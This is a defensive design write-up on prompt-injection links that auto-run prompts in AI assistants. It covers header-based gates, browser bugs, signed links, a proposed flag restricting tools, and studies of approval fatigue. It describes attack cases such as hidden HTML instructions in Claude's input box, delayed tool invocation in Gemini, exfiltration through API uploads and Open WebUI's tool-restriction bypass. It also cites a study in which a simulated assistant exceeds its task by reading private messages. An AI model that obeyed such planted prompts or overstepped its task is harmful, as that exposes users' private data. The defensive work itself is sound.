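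The assistant's developers therefore have to choose whether to auto-run prompts when the value is `none`. If they do, Ana's searches work as before, but so does a stranger's link in her desktop mail program. If they don't, the link can only fill in the prompt, but Ana has to press Enter a second time for every search, which removes most of the reason for auto-run. A check that allows `none` still stops links on websites and in webmail from running prompts, which is a real improvement, but an attacker can send the same message to many people, and some of them will open it in an app.

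Tenable doesn't say which choice OpenAI made. Someone with a ChatGPT account could test this by opening a link that contains a harmless question, first from webmail and then from a desktop mail program.

### Web pages that produced none by mistake

Letting `none` run also relies on browsers never sending it for a link on a web page, but they sometimes have. According to *Request for Position* (Griffis, 2022), Chromium gets the cause of a request from its user interface, whereas Firefox guessed it from the type of request and whether there was a referring page. A web page can hide that it is the referrer, so the guess could be wrong.

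terjanq, in *Fetch Metadata Headers contain invalid value for Sec-Fetch-Site for meta redirects*, found that a page in a test version of Firefox could produce `none` by redirecting its visitor with an HTML tag. Mozilla fixed this in version 88, before it enabled the headers for everyone. A later error affected ordinary users. Mozilla's *window.open() with noreferrer has invalid Sec-Fetch-Site=none*, a test for the repaired behavior, has a page open another site in a new window after a user gesture, with an option that hides the referrer. The request should be `cross-site`, but Firefox had been sending `none`.

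The fix came in Firefox 145, in November 2025 (Tenable, *CVE-2025-13018*, 2025). Firefox no longer treats a request as started by the user when it lacks the information to decide (Friedberger, *Make sec-fetch user-triggered check default to secure*, 2025). OpenAI had announced its gate in July. If that gate ran prompts from requests marked `none`, a hostile page could probably have passed it in Firefox for about four months, with a single click from the visitor.

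Safari had a similar bug with frames, which display one page inside another. Niemczura (2023), in *Incorrect Sec-Fetch-Site values on iframes*, reported that a frame with its referrer hidden always produced `none`, whichever site contained it. A developer who followed up could not find a usable signal in Safari on macOS for whether the user had started a request. The fix came in April 2024, after a commenter wrote that their organization was using the headers for security checks in every browser except Safari.

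A server can guard against the frame error without waiting for a browser update. Another header, Sec-Fetch-Dest, is `document` for a page that fills the tab and `iframe` for one in a frame. One participant in the Safari discussion argued that a Sec-Fetch-Site value of `none` is never correct for a frame, because navigation from the browser's own controls always takes the whole tab. The server can refuse to auto-run any prompt in a frame unless it belongs to an approved embedding feature.

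On Android, a page could get the same result by redirecting to an intent, a link that opens an app, and naming Chrome itself as the app. Chrome then opened the target as though no other page had started the request, so the method bypassed both SameSite=Strict cookies and checks on Sec-Fetch-Site. The researcher Axel Chong discovered the method, which The Daily Swig describes in *Chromium bug allowed SameSite cookie bypass on Android devices*.

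Chromium's developers decided not to trust intents, partly because other apps on the phone might be hostile. Mozilla rejected a similar position for desktop links. A camera app opens the browser through the same kind of hand-off as an intent, but Chong said the header needed a separate fix from the cookies, so the table lists QR codes as uncertain. A developer who prints QR codes containing prompts should test the header's value on actual phones.

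### The Referer header

Unlike Sec-Fetch-Site, the Referer header identifies the page that contained a link, or at least that page's origin. The developers could use it to let prompts run from a documentation site they have approved. A hostile page can't put another site's address in the header, so a Referer from the approved site is good evidence that the link was there. But if visitors can post comments on the site, one of them may have written the link.

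A missing Referer is much less useful, because the page that contains the link can suppress the header by adding `noreferrer` to the link. A Mozilla contributor discussing the feature recommended it for privacy when linking to other sites from blogs and forums. Mozilla's *Support "noreferrer" for window.open()* records the addition of the same option for windows that scripts open. An attacker can use either option to remove the Referer from the request, which then lacks one just as a search from the address bar does. A gate that treated a missing Referer as proof of a typed address would repeat Firefox's mistake.

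If the gate requires an approved Referer, a few legitimate users lose auto-run because a privacy tool or a company network removes the header. In that case, the prompt should stay in the input box, where the user can send it with one keypress.

Sec-Fetch-Site is better than Referer for detecting outside links because the linking page can't suppress it. Developers can use Sec-Fetch-Site to detect that a prompt came from another site, then use Referer to check whether that site is one of the few they accept prompts from.

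### Messages from other pages and apps

Neither header helps when partners embed the assistant in their pages. The chat has already loaded when the surrounding page sends it a prompt, so there is no new page request to inspect. But the browser attaches the sender's origin to each message between pages, and the sender can't change it. The chat's script can compare that origin with the list of approved partners before it accepts the prompt.

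The script has to compare the whole origin, because one that only checks whether the value starts with `https://partner.example` will also accept `https://partner.example.attacker.example`. The value `null` should never be on the list, because any site can create a restricted frame with that origin. Users notice the check only if their company isn't on the list or has moved to a new address. The embedded chat then stops accepting prompts until someone updates the list.

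Chrome for Developers' *Add extra HTTP Request Headers* explains how an Android app that opens a web page in Chrome can attach its own headers. For most headers, Chrome requires proof that the same owner controls both the app and the site. The assistant's Android app could use such a header to mark prompts that Ana typed in the app, so the server could distinguish them from links in her mail app. This wouldn't identify prompts from anyone else's app, and according to the same guide, other browsers may behave differently.

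### Signed and single-use links

Suppose the company wants to put its "Plan my week" button back in its emails. The link would arrive as `cross-site` from webmail and as `none` from a desktop mail program, just like a stranger's. To recognize its own link, the server can add a signature to it:

`signature = HMAC(key, account + expiry time + prompt)`

HMAC is a function that computes a short code from a message and a secret key. Without the key, an attacker can't compute the right code for a new message. When the link arrives, the server takes the prompt and expiry time from the address and the account from Ana's session, and repeats the calculation. If someone has changed one word of the prompt, the new code won't match the one in the link. The server should combine the three values in a fixed format, so that an attacker can't move text from one to another without changing the code.

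Including the account stops an attacker from getting a signed link for their own account and sending it to Ana. It doesn't help if the company signs text someone else wrote. If a colleague can have the assistant email Ana a task in the colleague's own words, the signature proves only that the company sent the email. The button is safe only if the company's developers write the prompt themselves.

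A signed link works until it expires, so anyone with access to Ana's session can use it again, and Ana can run it twice by accident. A single-use link prevents this because the server stores a random code with the prompt and deletes the code after the first visit. But then the link fails if Ana reloads the page or opens the email again on her phone. Security software that opens links to inspect them may also use up the code before she sees the message, unless the server counts a visit only when Ana is logged in. If a link has expired or been used, the server can put the prompt in the input box so that Ana can send it with one keypress instead of getting an error.

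Signatures don't work for searches, because the text doesn't exist until Ana types it. The assistant could instead give her a personal search template with a secret in the address, next to the `%s` that stands for her search terms. Her searches and a stranger's link would both arrive as `none`, but only her searches would contain the secret.

Ana would have to install the template in each browser she uses. Anyone who found the secret in her browser history or in server logs could write links that passed the gate for her account until she replaced the secret. Someone who searches this way fifty times a day may accept the setup and the risk, but most people would probably rather press Enter again.

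## Deciding what the gate switches off and where it is enforced

An externally initiated prompt is one that reached the assistant by any route other than the user typing it there. Once an origin gate recognizes such a prompt, the developers of assistant.example must decide which actions the prompt may trigger and enforce that limit in a part of the software that neither the link nor the prompt can influence.

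### Five responses to a stranger's prompt

| Response | Attacks it stops | Legitimate uses it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Run normally | none | none |
| Run without private data or outbound tools | theft of mail, files and memories | questions about the user's own data; buttons that summarize a web page |
| Allow reading but not changes | false memories, sent emails, new agents and schedules | links that create a task or a calendar entry |
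| Prefill only | all attacks that rely on auto-run | searching with a single press of Enter |
| Ignore the text | all attacks through the link's text | search templates, browser menus, share buttons |

A chatbot can reasonably run the prompt normally if it has no privileged tools, which are functions that read private data, change something or send data out.

Blocking access to private data and outbound tools would have stopped the theft in Reprompt, SearchLeak and RovoBlast. Memories and past conversations have to count as private data, since Reprompt could take both. The page also has to stop loading outside images in that chat, because SearchLeak sent data out through an image rather than a tool.

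This response breaks Ana's search for her unread emails. It also breaks "Summarize with AI" buttons, because the assistant has to fetch the page before it can summarize it. A narrow exception can keep the buttons working. Willison describes a rule in Anthropic's `web_fetch` tool, which could open only exact addresses that the user had entered or a companion search tool had returned. Under a similar rule, assistant.example could fetch the address in the link but never one the model composed. The link's author wrote that address without seeing Ana's emails, so the address can't contain text from them.

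Anthropic's rule left a loophole by also letting the tool open addresses it found in pages it had already fetched. A hostile site could offer a series of nested links and learn private text from which ones the assistant followed. The exception should therefore cover only the address in the link itself.

A rule that lets the assistant read but not make changes stops a different set of attacks than a rule against private data and outbound tools. It would have prevented AgentForger's agent and the false memories that companies tried to plant, but not Reprompt, which only read data and fetched web addresses. Fetching an address looks like reading even when the address contains private text. Developers who want strangers' prompts to run automatically should therefore probably apply both rules. The assistant could then still answer from general knowledge and summarize one page, which is enough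 for Firefox's menu and most searches.

Prefilling stops every attack in which the victim only clicks, and it requires just one extra keypress from legitimate users. Anthropic, whose coding assistant Claude Code accepts prompts from links, suggests putting such links in monitoring alerts and in runbooks, the written procedures that engineers follow during an outage. An engineer who opens one is already at the keyboard and can press Enter. If Claude Code ignored the text, those links would lose most of their value. Ignoring the text makes sense when a route has no legitimate visitors but the developers can't delete it yet.

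Whichever response the developers choose has to cover the other settings in the link too. If the assistant discards a stranger's prompt but accepts a template that turns on the mail connector, the connector will be active when Ana types her own first message.

### Limiting auto-run and limiting tools

The protection that Tenable reports in ChatGPT applies to "auto-submit", so it controls whether a prompt runs automatically. Tenable mentions no limit on the tools a prompt can use after the user sends it. This kind of gate no longer applies once Ana presses Enter, whereas a tool gate would still keep certain tools off.

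llama-server, the program that Corona examined, has the opposite arrangement, because it asks before each tool call but not before running a link's prompt. That approval step treats Ana's own prompts and a stranger's alike.

Several products document limits on what links can run automatically. *Deeplinks*, a guide to links for the code editor Cursor, states that they "never trigger automatic execution". When a prompt comes from an external link, Claude Code shows a warning saying so until the user sends or clears the prompt. After that, the same permission rules apply as in any other session.

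The code editor Zed comes closest to recording a prompt's origin. It used to package a link's text with an `auto_submit` setting. The setting was false for links, but other code could set it to true. Barmase's change to Zed's code, *agent_ui*, gave prompts from links their own data type, without that setting, so a developer who adds a feature later can't pass the wrong value by mistake. An automated test checks that the text is in the input box and that no message has gone to the model. But Zed uses the type only to withhold auto-run and show a warning. When the user sends the prompt, the warning disappears and the agent has its usual tools.

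As of December 2026, no company with a major assistant appears to have documented a gate that disables tools when a prompt comes from a link, though some may have one they haven't published. The closest documented behavior is in Google's Gemini. According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Gemini generally didn't call certain sensitive tools while it was processing untrusted data. That limit depended on what Gemini was reading, such as a document, and not on how the user's prompt had arrived.

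### A proposed gate flag

The design below for assistant.example is therefore a proposal, not a description of an existing product. It stores the gate's decision in a gate flag, called `external`, which determines what later parts of the system do.

```
when a page request brings prompt text:
    external = not came_by_trusted_route(request)
    id = new_random_id()
    store(id, session, text, external)
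    send_page(id, text)

when the page sends a chat message:
    if the message has an id:
        prompt = load(id, session)
        chat.external = chat.external or prompt.external
    run_model(chat)

when the model requests a tool:
    if chat.external and tool not in ALLOWED_FOR_EXTERNAL:
        refuse
    else if the user may use the tool:
        run it

when a chat starts a sub-agent or schedules a task:
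    child.external = chat.external
```

The server sets the flag when the link first arrives, using Sec-Fetch-Site or another sign of the prompt's origin. If Ana has to log in first, the server stores the prompt before redirecting her and moves the record to her new session.

The record has to belong to one session. Otherwise an attacker could create a prompt in their own browser by a trusted route, then try to make Ana's browser submit that prompt's id. If the server can't find a record for an id, it should refuse the message or treat it as external.

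The old code that read `q` in the browser has to be removed, because it could send the link's text without an id, and the server would treat it as something Ana had typed. Text after the `#` in a link and messages from an embedding page never reach the server in a page request, so the page's script has to register those prompts with the server before sending them.

The `or` in the second block means that a message can turn the flag on but not off. Similarly, in *APPA* (2026), a proposal for controlling how information flows through agents, each new value that enters the agent's work can keep or tighten the limits but never loosen them.

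The server checks the flag when the model requests a tool. This check runs outside the model, so a prompt cannot change the result. In AgentForger, by contrast, the prompt could edit the approval settings. Developers can also tell the model that a prompt came from a link, which may make it more careful, but that instruction is only more text for the model to interpret.

No URL parameter should be able to set the flag either. Open WebUI, a self-hosted chat interface, allowed this with an internal value called `bypass_filter`, which told the server to skip the check on which models a user could access. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2758* (2026) explains that the web framework filled the value from the request URL. Any logged-in user could therefore set it to true and use models reserved for administrators.

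The developers had written the value as an ordinary function argument for use inside the server, and nothing in the function's code mentioned the URL. They fixed the flaw a day after receiving the report. According to Corgea's *Authenticated users can bypass model access control via exposed query parameter*, Open WebUI now keeps the value in a part of the request's data that only server code can set. The `external` flag should be kept in a similar place.

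### Why the flag covers the whole chat

In the pseudocode, one external prompt restricts the rest of the conversation. This is crude, since Ana might ask an unrelated question ten minutes later and find the mail tool still off. But the model reads the whole conversation each time it answers, and the server can't tell which sentences led to a tool call.

*Kairos* (2026), a system that checks agents from the outside, faces the same difficulty. Its monitor observes what an agent reads and what it then does, but not how the reading leads to the action. *Kairos* describes tracking individual values through a model as an open problem, and notes that labeling an agent's whole context marks much of its output as untrusted.

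*Trident* (2026) proposes a finer method that labels each value and checks each argument of a tool call. In its example, an agent pays a caterer's untrusted invoice. The amount may come from the invoice if it is below a cap, but the account number must come from the caterer's existing record, so a forged invoice can't redirect the payment. The planning component works with references to untrusted text and doesn't receive the text itself until the software discloses it.

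This method doesn't suit prompt links well. An invoice is data for a task the user set, but the text in a prompt link is the task itself. If the planner can't read that text, it has nothing to plan. If the system accepts the text as Ana's request, the later checks rest on the false assumption that the request came from her.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) would require every action to follow from an authenticated user's instruction. The software would have to check who wrote the instruction, not only whose session it arrived in, because a stranger's prompt arrives in Ana's authenticated session. Finer labels could still help after the flag has restricted a chat. For example, the chat might be able to save a calendar entry if Ana chose the date herself.

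### When the server may clear the flag

Clearing the flag at Ana's next message can let the attack through, even though she typed that message herself, because the stranger's text is still in the conversation. Suppose a link asks the assistant to greet Ana and, the next time she writes, to count her unread emails. The flag blocks the mail tool, so Ana sees only a greeting. She types "Thanks". If the server then clears the flag, the model processes the conversation again with the mail tool available, and may carry out the stranger's request.

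Gemini had a weakness of this kind. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* describes an email with instructions for Gemini to carry out later, when the user made their next request or used a trigger word. The instructions entered the conversation when the victim asked Gemini to summarize the email. The later attack on Gemini's memory used the same delay with a document. Gemini withheld its sensitive tools while reading the untrusted text, but followed the planted instruction after the user replied.

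SafeBreach (2026) used the technique when Google's protections stopped a hidden instruction from immediately activating an unrelated agent. Its researchers could tell Gemini to wait until the user wrote something like "Thanks" and then use the agent that controls Google Home devices. Both Gemini attacks are indirect prompt injections, but a link's text would also remain in the conversation.

The simplest safe way to clear the flag is to start a new chat that contains nothing from the old one. Ana can retype her question there and use all her tools. If the assistant copies the old answer into the new chat, the new chat has to be flagged too, because the stranger's prompt may have shaped that answer.

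Ana could also read the stranger's prompt and accept it as her own. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, has a strict version of this rule. The system shows the user the exact untrusted text. If the user accepts it, the system makes a new trusted copy and leaves the original marked as untrusted. In *PerMIT*'s example, an attacker plants text through one tool call in the first session and needs a sensitive tool in the second. The text can't reach that tool until the user has seen it and accepted it for that particular use. The protection then depends on a single decision by the user, which an attacker will try to influence.

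For assistant.example, letting Ana approve a single tool call is safer than clearing the flag. If she allows one calendar entry, the mail tool stays off, and the calendar tool is off again after that entry. The confirmation screen then has to make clear what she is allowing.

The model should never be able to clear the flag, even when Ana appears to have asked it to. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a small programming language for studying agents, with an operation that marks an untrusted value as trusted. If untrusted data influenced the decision to use that operation, the result stays untrusted. Similarly, a request to clear the flag can't be trusted if it came from a model that had been reading the stranger's prompt, so Ana has to use a control outside the chat.

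### Sub-agents, schedules and memories

A sub-agent is another agent that the assistant starts to handle part of a task. If it started without the flag, a stranger could write a prompt that gets the restricted assistant to pass the job to an unrestricted one. A scheduled task raises the same problem because it can run hours later, after Ana has closed the tab and the original request has ended. The server therefore has to save the flag with the task, not only with the open connection.

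Saved data can carry a stranger's influence into an agent's later work. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* requires marks on sensitive data to persist across sessions. *Trident* treats data that an agent wrote during one task as untrusted at the start of the next, so an earlier attack can't return as a trusted input.

If assistant.example applied this to memories, every memory from a restricted chat would need the flag, and any later chat that loaded one would become restricted too. A single share button could turn off Ana's mail tool in all her chats. *Trident* calls this kind of spread "label creep". The developers can avoid it by not saving memories from restricted chats. A few people would miss a memory they wanted, but they could save it from a new chat.

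### Why the server has to choose the tools

A developer might put the tool limit in the page's script instead. The script would send the server the full list of Ana's tools with her own prompts and a shorter list with a stranger's prompt. This works only if nobody can send the full list with the stranger's prompt.

An AI agent built by GitHub Security Lab (2026) found a flaw in Open WebUI, now listed as CVE-2026-45350. Chat requests could list the tools to use in the parameters `tool_ids` and `tool_servers`. The server looked up each tool and made it available to the model without checking whether the sender was allowed to use it. It also called the tool with the access token stored on the server, so the call had the server's privileges.

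Corgea's *Open WebUI's chat completion API allows tool restrictions to be bypassed* reproduces the demonstration. An administrator connected a web-fetching tool and set it to private, which should have prevented ordinary users from using it. An ordinary user then sent a chat request naming the tool's ID, and the model used the tool to fetch a file. The private setting hid the tool from the user but did not stop the server from running it.

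Open WebUI fixed the flaw in two stages. Version 0.7.0 began checking permissions for tools stored in Open WebUI itself, and version 0.8.6 added a check for tools on outside servers. MITRE's *CVE-2026-45350* (2026), the official record, lists only 0.8.6 as the fixed version. This is the safer advice, because the demonstrated attack used a tool on an outside server and 0.7.0 was still exposed to it.

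The attacker in this case was a logged-in user with few privileges. But Open WebUI's links can also activate tools by ID, so the list of tools in a request may come from a stranger who wrote the link. It's unclear whether the page would have passed on the ID of a tool hidden from the victim.

The repaired check still wouldn't stop a prompt link from using tools the victim is allowed to use. Open WebUI now checks whether the user has permission, and Ana has permission to read her own mail. The last condition in the pseudocode is also a permission check, so the flag is a separate condition before it. Both conditions belong in the code that runs the tool, where every request has to pass them, whether it comes from the page, the desktop app or a custom program that contacts the server directly.

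### Controls that ignore where the prompt came from

OpenAI has offered other ways to restrict tools, but they don't depend on a prompt's origin. The earlier one was a marker for consequential actions in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular purpose and can connect to outside services. LornaJane's *Add OpenAI flags to OpenAPI descriptions* explained how to add it soon after OpenAI introduced those connections in 2023. The developer of a service marks each operation as consequential or not:

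- If the marker is true, ChatGPT asks the user before every call and offers no "always allow" button.
- If it is false, ChatGPT shows the "always allow" button.
- If the developer leaves it out, operations that use GET count as false and all others as true.

OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* gives booking and paying for a hotel room as an example of a consequential action. The default for GET protects users better against accidental actions than against data theft. A GET request usually reads data, so it is unlikely to spend the user's money, but that data may be private. If Ana had chosen "always allow" for such an operation, the assistant could have run it in response to a stranger's prompt without asking her again.

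Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT* welcomed the marker in 2024 but found that ChatGPT's built-in tools lacked a comparable control, so text on a website could make ChatGPT save or delete memories. The post recommended that ChatGPT stop calling sensitive tools automatically once untrusted data was in the conversation, and that it track how trustworthy each chat was. That recommendation is close to the gate flag proposed here. OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs, but Microsoft uses the same property in Microsoft 365 Copilot and advises developers to set it to true for any action with side effects.

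In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a much broader control, Lockdown Mode, which switches off capabilities that could carry data out (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI offered it first to organizations and extended it to personal accounts in June. When it is on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request that an attacker could receive. ChatGPT also doesn't retrieve images from the web and may not show images in ordinary answers. Deep research and agent mode are off, ChatGPT can't download files, and code written in its Canvas editor can't use the network. OpenAI calls these limits deterministic because they don't depend on the model recognizing an attack.

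Lockdown Mode would make data theft by prompt link much harder, whichever route the link took. It applies the same restrictions to Ana's search and to a link in her desktop mail program, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. It protects less against other attacks. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, states that the setting doesn't change memory. Tenable's original example was a link telling ChatGPT to answer only "yes" from then on and to save that instruction. If the link ran, Lockdown Mode alone would not prevent this. The setting also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The help page doesn't mention Workspace Agents, so it's unclear whether the setting would have stopped AgentForger.

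For company accounts, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so administrators have to decide which actions to allow. OpenAI advises them to consider who can see the result of each action. For instance, a comment added to a document can reveal private data to any outsider who can open that document. The developers of assistant.example can use the same test when they choose which tools a restricted chat may keep.

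Ana can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat from a menu. She might do so often, because the mode restricts her own research as much as it does a stranger's prompt. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users. A gate flag could apply similar limits only to chats that began with a link, though this would depend on the gate classifying the link correctly.

### Two policies with invented numbers

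Suppose 100,000 prompts a month reach assistant.example through links and search templates. All the numbers below are invented.

| Source | Sec-Fetch-Site | Legitimate | Legitimate and needing a privileged tool | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address-bar searches | `none` | 60,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Links in desktop mail and chat apps | `none` | 4,000 | 800 | 50 |
| Links on other websites, including webmail | `cross-site` | 30,000 | 300 | 140 |
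| Links on the company's help pages | `same-site` | 5,800 | 900 | 10 |
| Total | | 99,800 | 5,000 | 200 |

The first policy is an auto-run gate. Prompts marked `none` run automatically with all tools, and the rest wait in the input box until the user presses Enter, which also gives them all tools. We assume that one in five people who find a malicious prompt there press Enter.

The second policy, a tool gate, lets every prompt in the table run automatically but blocks privileged tools, even after Ana's next message. The assistant may still fetch the exact address written in a link, so summary buttons work and the table doesn't count them as needing a privileged tool.

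| Result | Auto-run gate | Tool gate |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts that run with all tools | 80 | 0 |
| Malicious prompts that run without privileged tools | 0 | 200 |
| Legitimate prompts that need another keypress | 35,800 | 0 |
| Legitimate prompts that meet a refusal | 0 | 5,000 |

Of the 200 malicious prompts, the auto-run gate lets 50 from desktop apps run. It holds back the other 150, but people press Enter on 30 of them. The tool gate keeps all 200 away from Ana's data, but they can still show her misleading answers. Under both policies together, only 80 malicious prompts would run, all without privileged tools, but legitimate users would face the inconvenience of both.

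With these numbers, the tool gate protects more than the auto-run gate, and it also inconveniences users less as long as one refusal is less annoying than about seven extra keypresses (35,800 ÷ 5,000 = 7.16). That result depends heavily on what people use the assistant for. If 30 percent of address-bar searches needed the mail tool instead of 5 percent, refusals would rise to 20,000 and the break-even point would fall to 1.8 keypresses. For an assistant that people mainly use to search their mail, the auto-run gate might then work better, as might a tool gate that asks for approval instead of refusing.

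The developers can estimate the legitimate columns from their logs, but the malicious column is mostly guesswork, and attackers can change it. If attackers sent all 200 links to people who open them in desktop apps, the auto-run gate would stop none of the links and would still require 35,800 keypresses from legitimate users. The tool gate's results would stay the same.

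## Asking the user before the prompt runs

The comparison of the two policies relied on a guess that one in five people who find a malicious prompt in the input box press Enter. The real share depends on what the box shows and how closely people read it, and studies of similar decisions suggest it could be much higher.

### What Ana has to approve

Ana can judge a stranger's prompt only if she sees all the text the model will receive and knows it came from a link. Without a label showing its source, she might take it for one of the assistant's own suggestions. Declining should take no more effort than accepting. One click should empty the box, and the assistant shouldn't keep the text as a draft, because Ana might find it later without the label.

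When a link prefills the ordinary input box, Ana can also send the stranger's text by accident, by ignoring it and typing her own question after it. The developers of assistant.example could instead show the link's text in a separate panel, with buttons to send or discard it, and leave the input box empty.

When Ana presses Enter, she approves the prompt's text. Approving a tool call is a separate decision that allows one action, such as emailing a certain file to a certain person. She needs to make both decisions because the text may not show what the model will do with it. Pressing Enter therefore shouldn't clear the `external` flag. The prompt runs, but the mail tool stays off or requires her approval first.

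### Hidden text in Claude's input box

Claude's website prefilled prompts from links and waited for the user to send them. *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026), the technical report on Oasis Security's Claudy Day attack, showed that the input box could hide part of the prompt. Certain HTML tags in the link's `q` parameter, including any text inside their angle brackets, didn't appear in the box, but Claude received them when the user pressed Enter. An attacker could therefore hide whole instructions inside a tag. In a harmless example, the box showed only a request to summarize the news, while Claude also received a request for ten jokes about horses.

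The full prompt appeared in the conversation once the user sent it. An attentive user could then see what had happened, but Claude might already have acted.

The attack worked in a default session with no connectors. Claude could still search the user's past chats and memory, which might cover their health, money or work. Sending this data out was harder, because Claude refused to fetch suspicious addresses and its fetch tool wasn't available for the first message. But Claude could also run code that contacted a few approved hosts, including Anthropic's own API, which other programs use to access Claude. The hidden prompt included a key to the attacker's API account and had Claude upload a past conversation to that account's file storage.

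Another researcher, Rehberger, had already reported this upload route to Anthropic in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic first closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability, but later told Rehberger that such reports were in scope.

The third part of Claudy Day was an open redirect, a page on Anthropic's claude.com that forwarded visitors to any address written into its link. Google requires the address displayed in an ad to have the same hostname as the ad's link, so an attacker could have bought a search ad that displayed claude.com and led to the prepared prompt. The redirect made people more likely to open the link but didn't help hide the text. It probably wouldn't have bypassed a check on Sec-Fetch-Site, since a click on Google's results page would have made the request `cross-site`. But a gate that responded by prefilling the prompt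 would have changed nothing, because Claude's website already did that.

Anthropic had fixed the hidden-text flaw when Oasis Security published the attack in March 2026, but was still working on the upload route and the redirect. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026), a summary last updated on 27 May, gives the same status.

### Sending exactly what the box shows

Luz recommends removing HTML tags from any prompt that arrives in a link. That fixes this vulnerability, but it also damages legitimate prompts, such as a question about what the `<p>` tag does. A more general rule is that the text on the screen must be identical to the text the model receives. The assistant can show the link's text in the box as plain characters, including any tags, and then send the contents of the box instead of the original value of `q`. Any cleaning has to happen before the user sees the text.

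Some characters have no visible form, so two texts can look the same and still differ. The code editor Zed deals with some of these. Barmase made the cleaning part of Zed's data type for prompts from links, so the rest of the program can't create such a prompt without cleaning it first. The code applies these rules:

- It removes control characters, except tabs and line breaks.
- It removes twelve characters that control the direction of text. Languages such as Arabic and Hebrew need them, but they can also make a sentence appear in a different order from the one the model reads.
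- It cuts three or more line breaks in a row down to two.
- It discards the prompt if nothing is left.

Zed then puts the text in the input box under the heading "Review before sending", with a note that it came from an external link. The user can dismiss this warning without sending the prompt.

The rules have gaps. Zero-width characters pass through, and one of Zed's tests checks that an emoji containing one is kept. The code also doesn't remove Unicode's invisible copy of the Latin letters. Unless the editor makes these characters visible some other way, they could carry text that the user can't see. The line-break rule restarts its count after any other character, so lines containing a single space would get through. A stricter design could show a mark for each hidden character outside an emoji, which would also tell the user that something is odd about the link.

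### Prompts too long to read

An attacker can also hide instructions by pushing them below the visible part of a message, as PromptFiction did. To guard against this, Anthropic made Claude Code show a longer warning when a link's prompt exceeds 1,000 characters. The warning includes the character count and tells the user to scroll through the full text before pressing Enter. Zed's warning doesn't do this.

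A count helps Ana notice that there is more text, but she still has to read it. Anthropic's *Open Claude Desktop with a link* gives the desktop app's prompt limit as roughly 14,000 characters. That is over 2,000 words, or about ten minutes of careful reading, and few people will spend that long on a prompt they opened with one click. A much lower limit would break legitimate uses such as Firefox's menu, which sends whatever passage the user selected. The panel could show both the beginning and the end of a long prompt, but an attacker can put the instructions in the middle. For long prompts, the developers should rely on the tool limits and treat Ana's approval as extra protection.

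### A harmless request about a hostile page

Even a short, fully visible prompt can be dangerous if it asks for a summary of a page that contains instructions for the model. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes the same problem when a user asks about a public pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). Text in the pull request could trick the model into making sensitive tool calls.

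The success rate of hostile content varies greatly between models. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Hostile content succeeded in an average of 0.09 percent of attempts against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, and in 19 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access in OpenAI's own coding tool. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks aimed at the newer ones might succeed more often.

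Ana can't find the hidden instructions by reading the prompt, so only a question asked later, when the model requests a tool, could protect her. That question can be hard to answer too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that it breaks their own rule.

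Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged six legitimate requests and six that violated the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Violating requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
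| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen's benefit over the log is uncertain because the adjusted difference could be anywhere from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the violating requests, although judging requests was their only task in the study.

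The last screen follows four principles: quote the user's original instructions, show the exact action, state its combined effect in one sentence, and link that sentence to the evidence. The first principle must change for prompt links, because the attacker may have written the instructions. If the screen quotes them as Ana's request, emailing the attacker will look like what she asked for. The screen should present them as text from a link.

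Automated reviewers can make the same mistake. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model decides whether each risky action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model sees only the user's messages and the tool calls, and treats the messages as evidence of what the user has authorized. A prompt from a link becomes a user message when the user presses Enter, and Anthropic describes no separate treatment for it. Anthropic did design the check never to approve some categories of action, such as sending secrets to an outside service, whatever the messages contain.

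### How often people approve without reading

In the largest recent experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, a decline usually called approval fatigue.

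Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, and auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. Still, Anthropic found that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in actual use. This is consistent with the test results but is weak evidence on its own, since most of the requests were probably safe.

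Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 people who had to approve each action allowed 40 percent of those seven. Some may have seemed helpful, since 88 percent of these people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. They allowed 32 percent of the other six. About a third let the assistant read private messages it had no reason to see.

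People describe their own habits as more cautious. In a survey of 115 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher.

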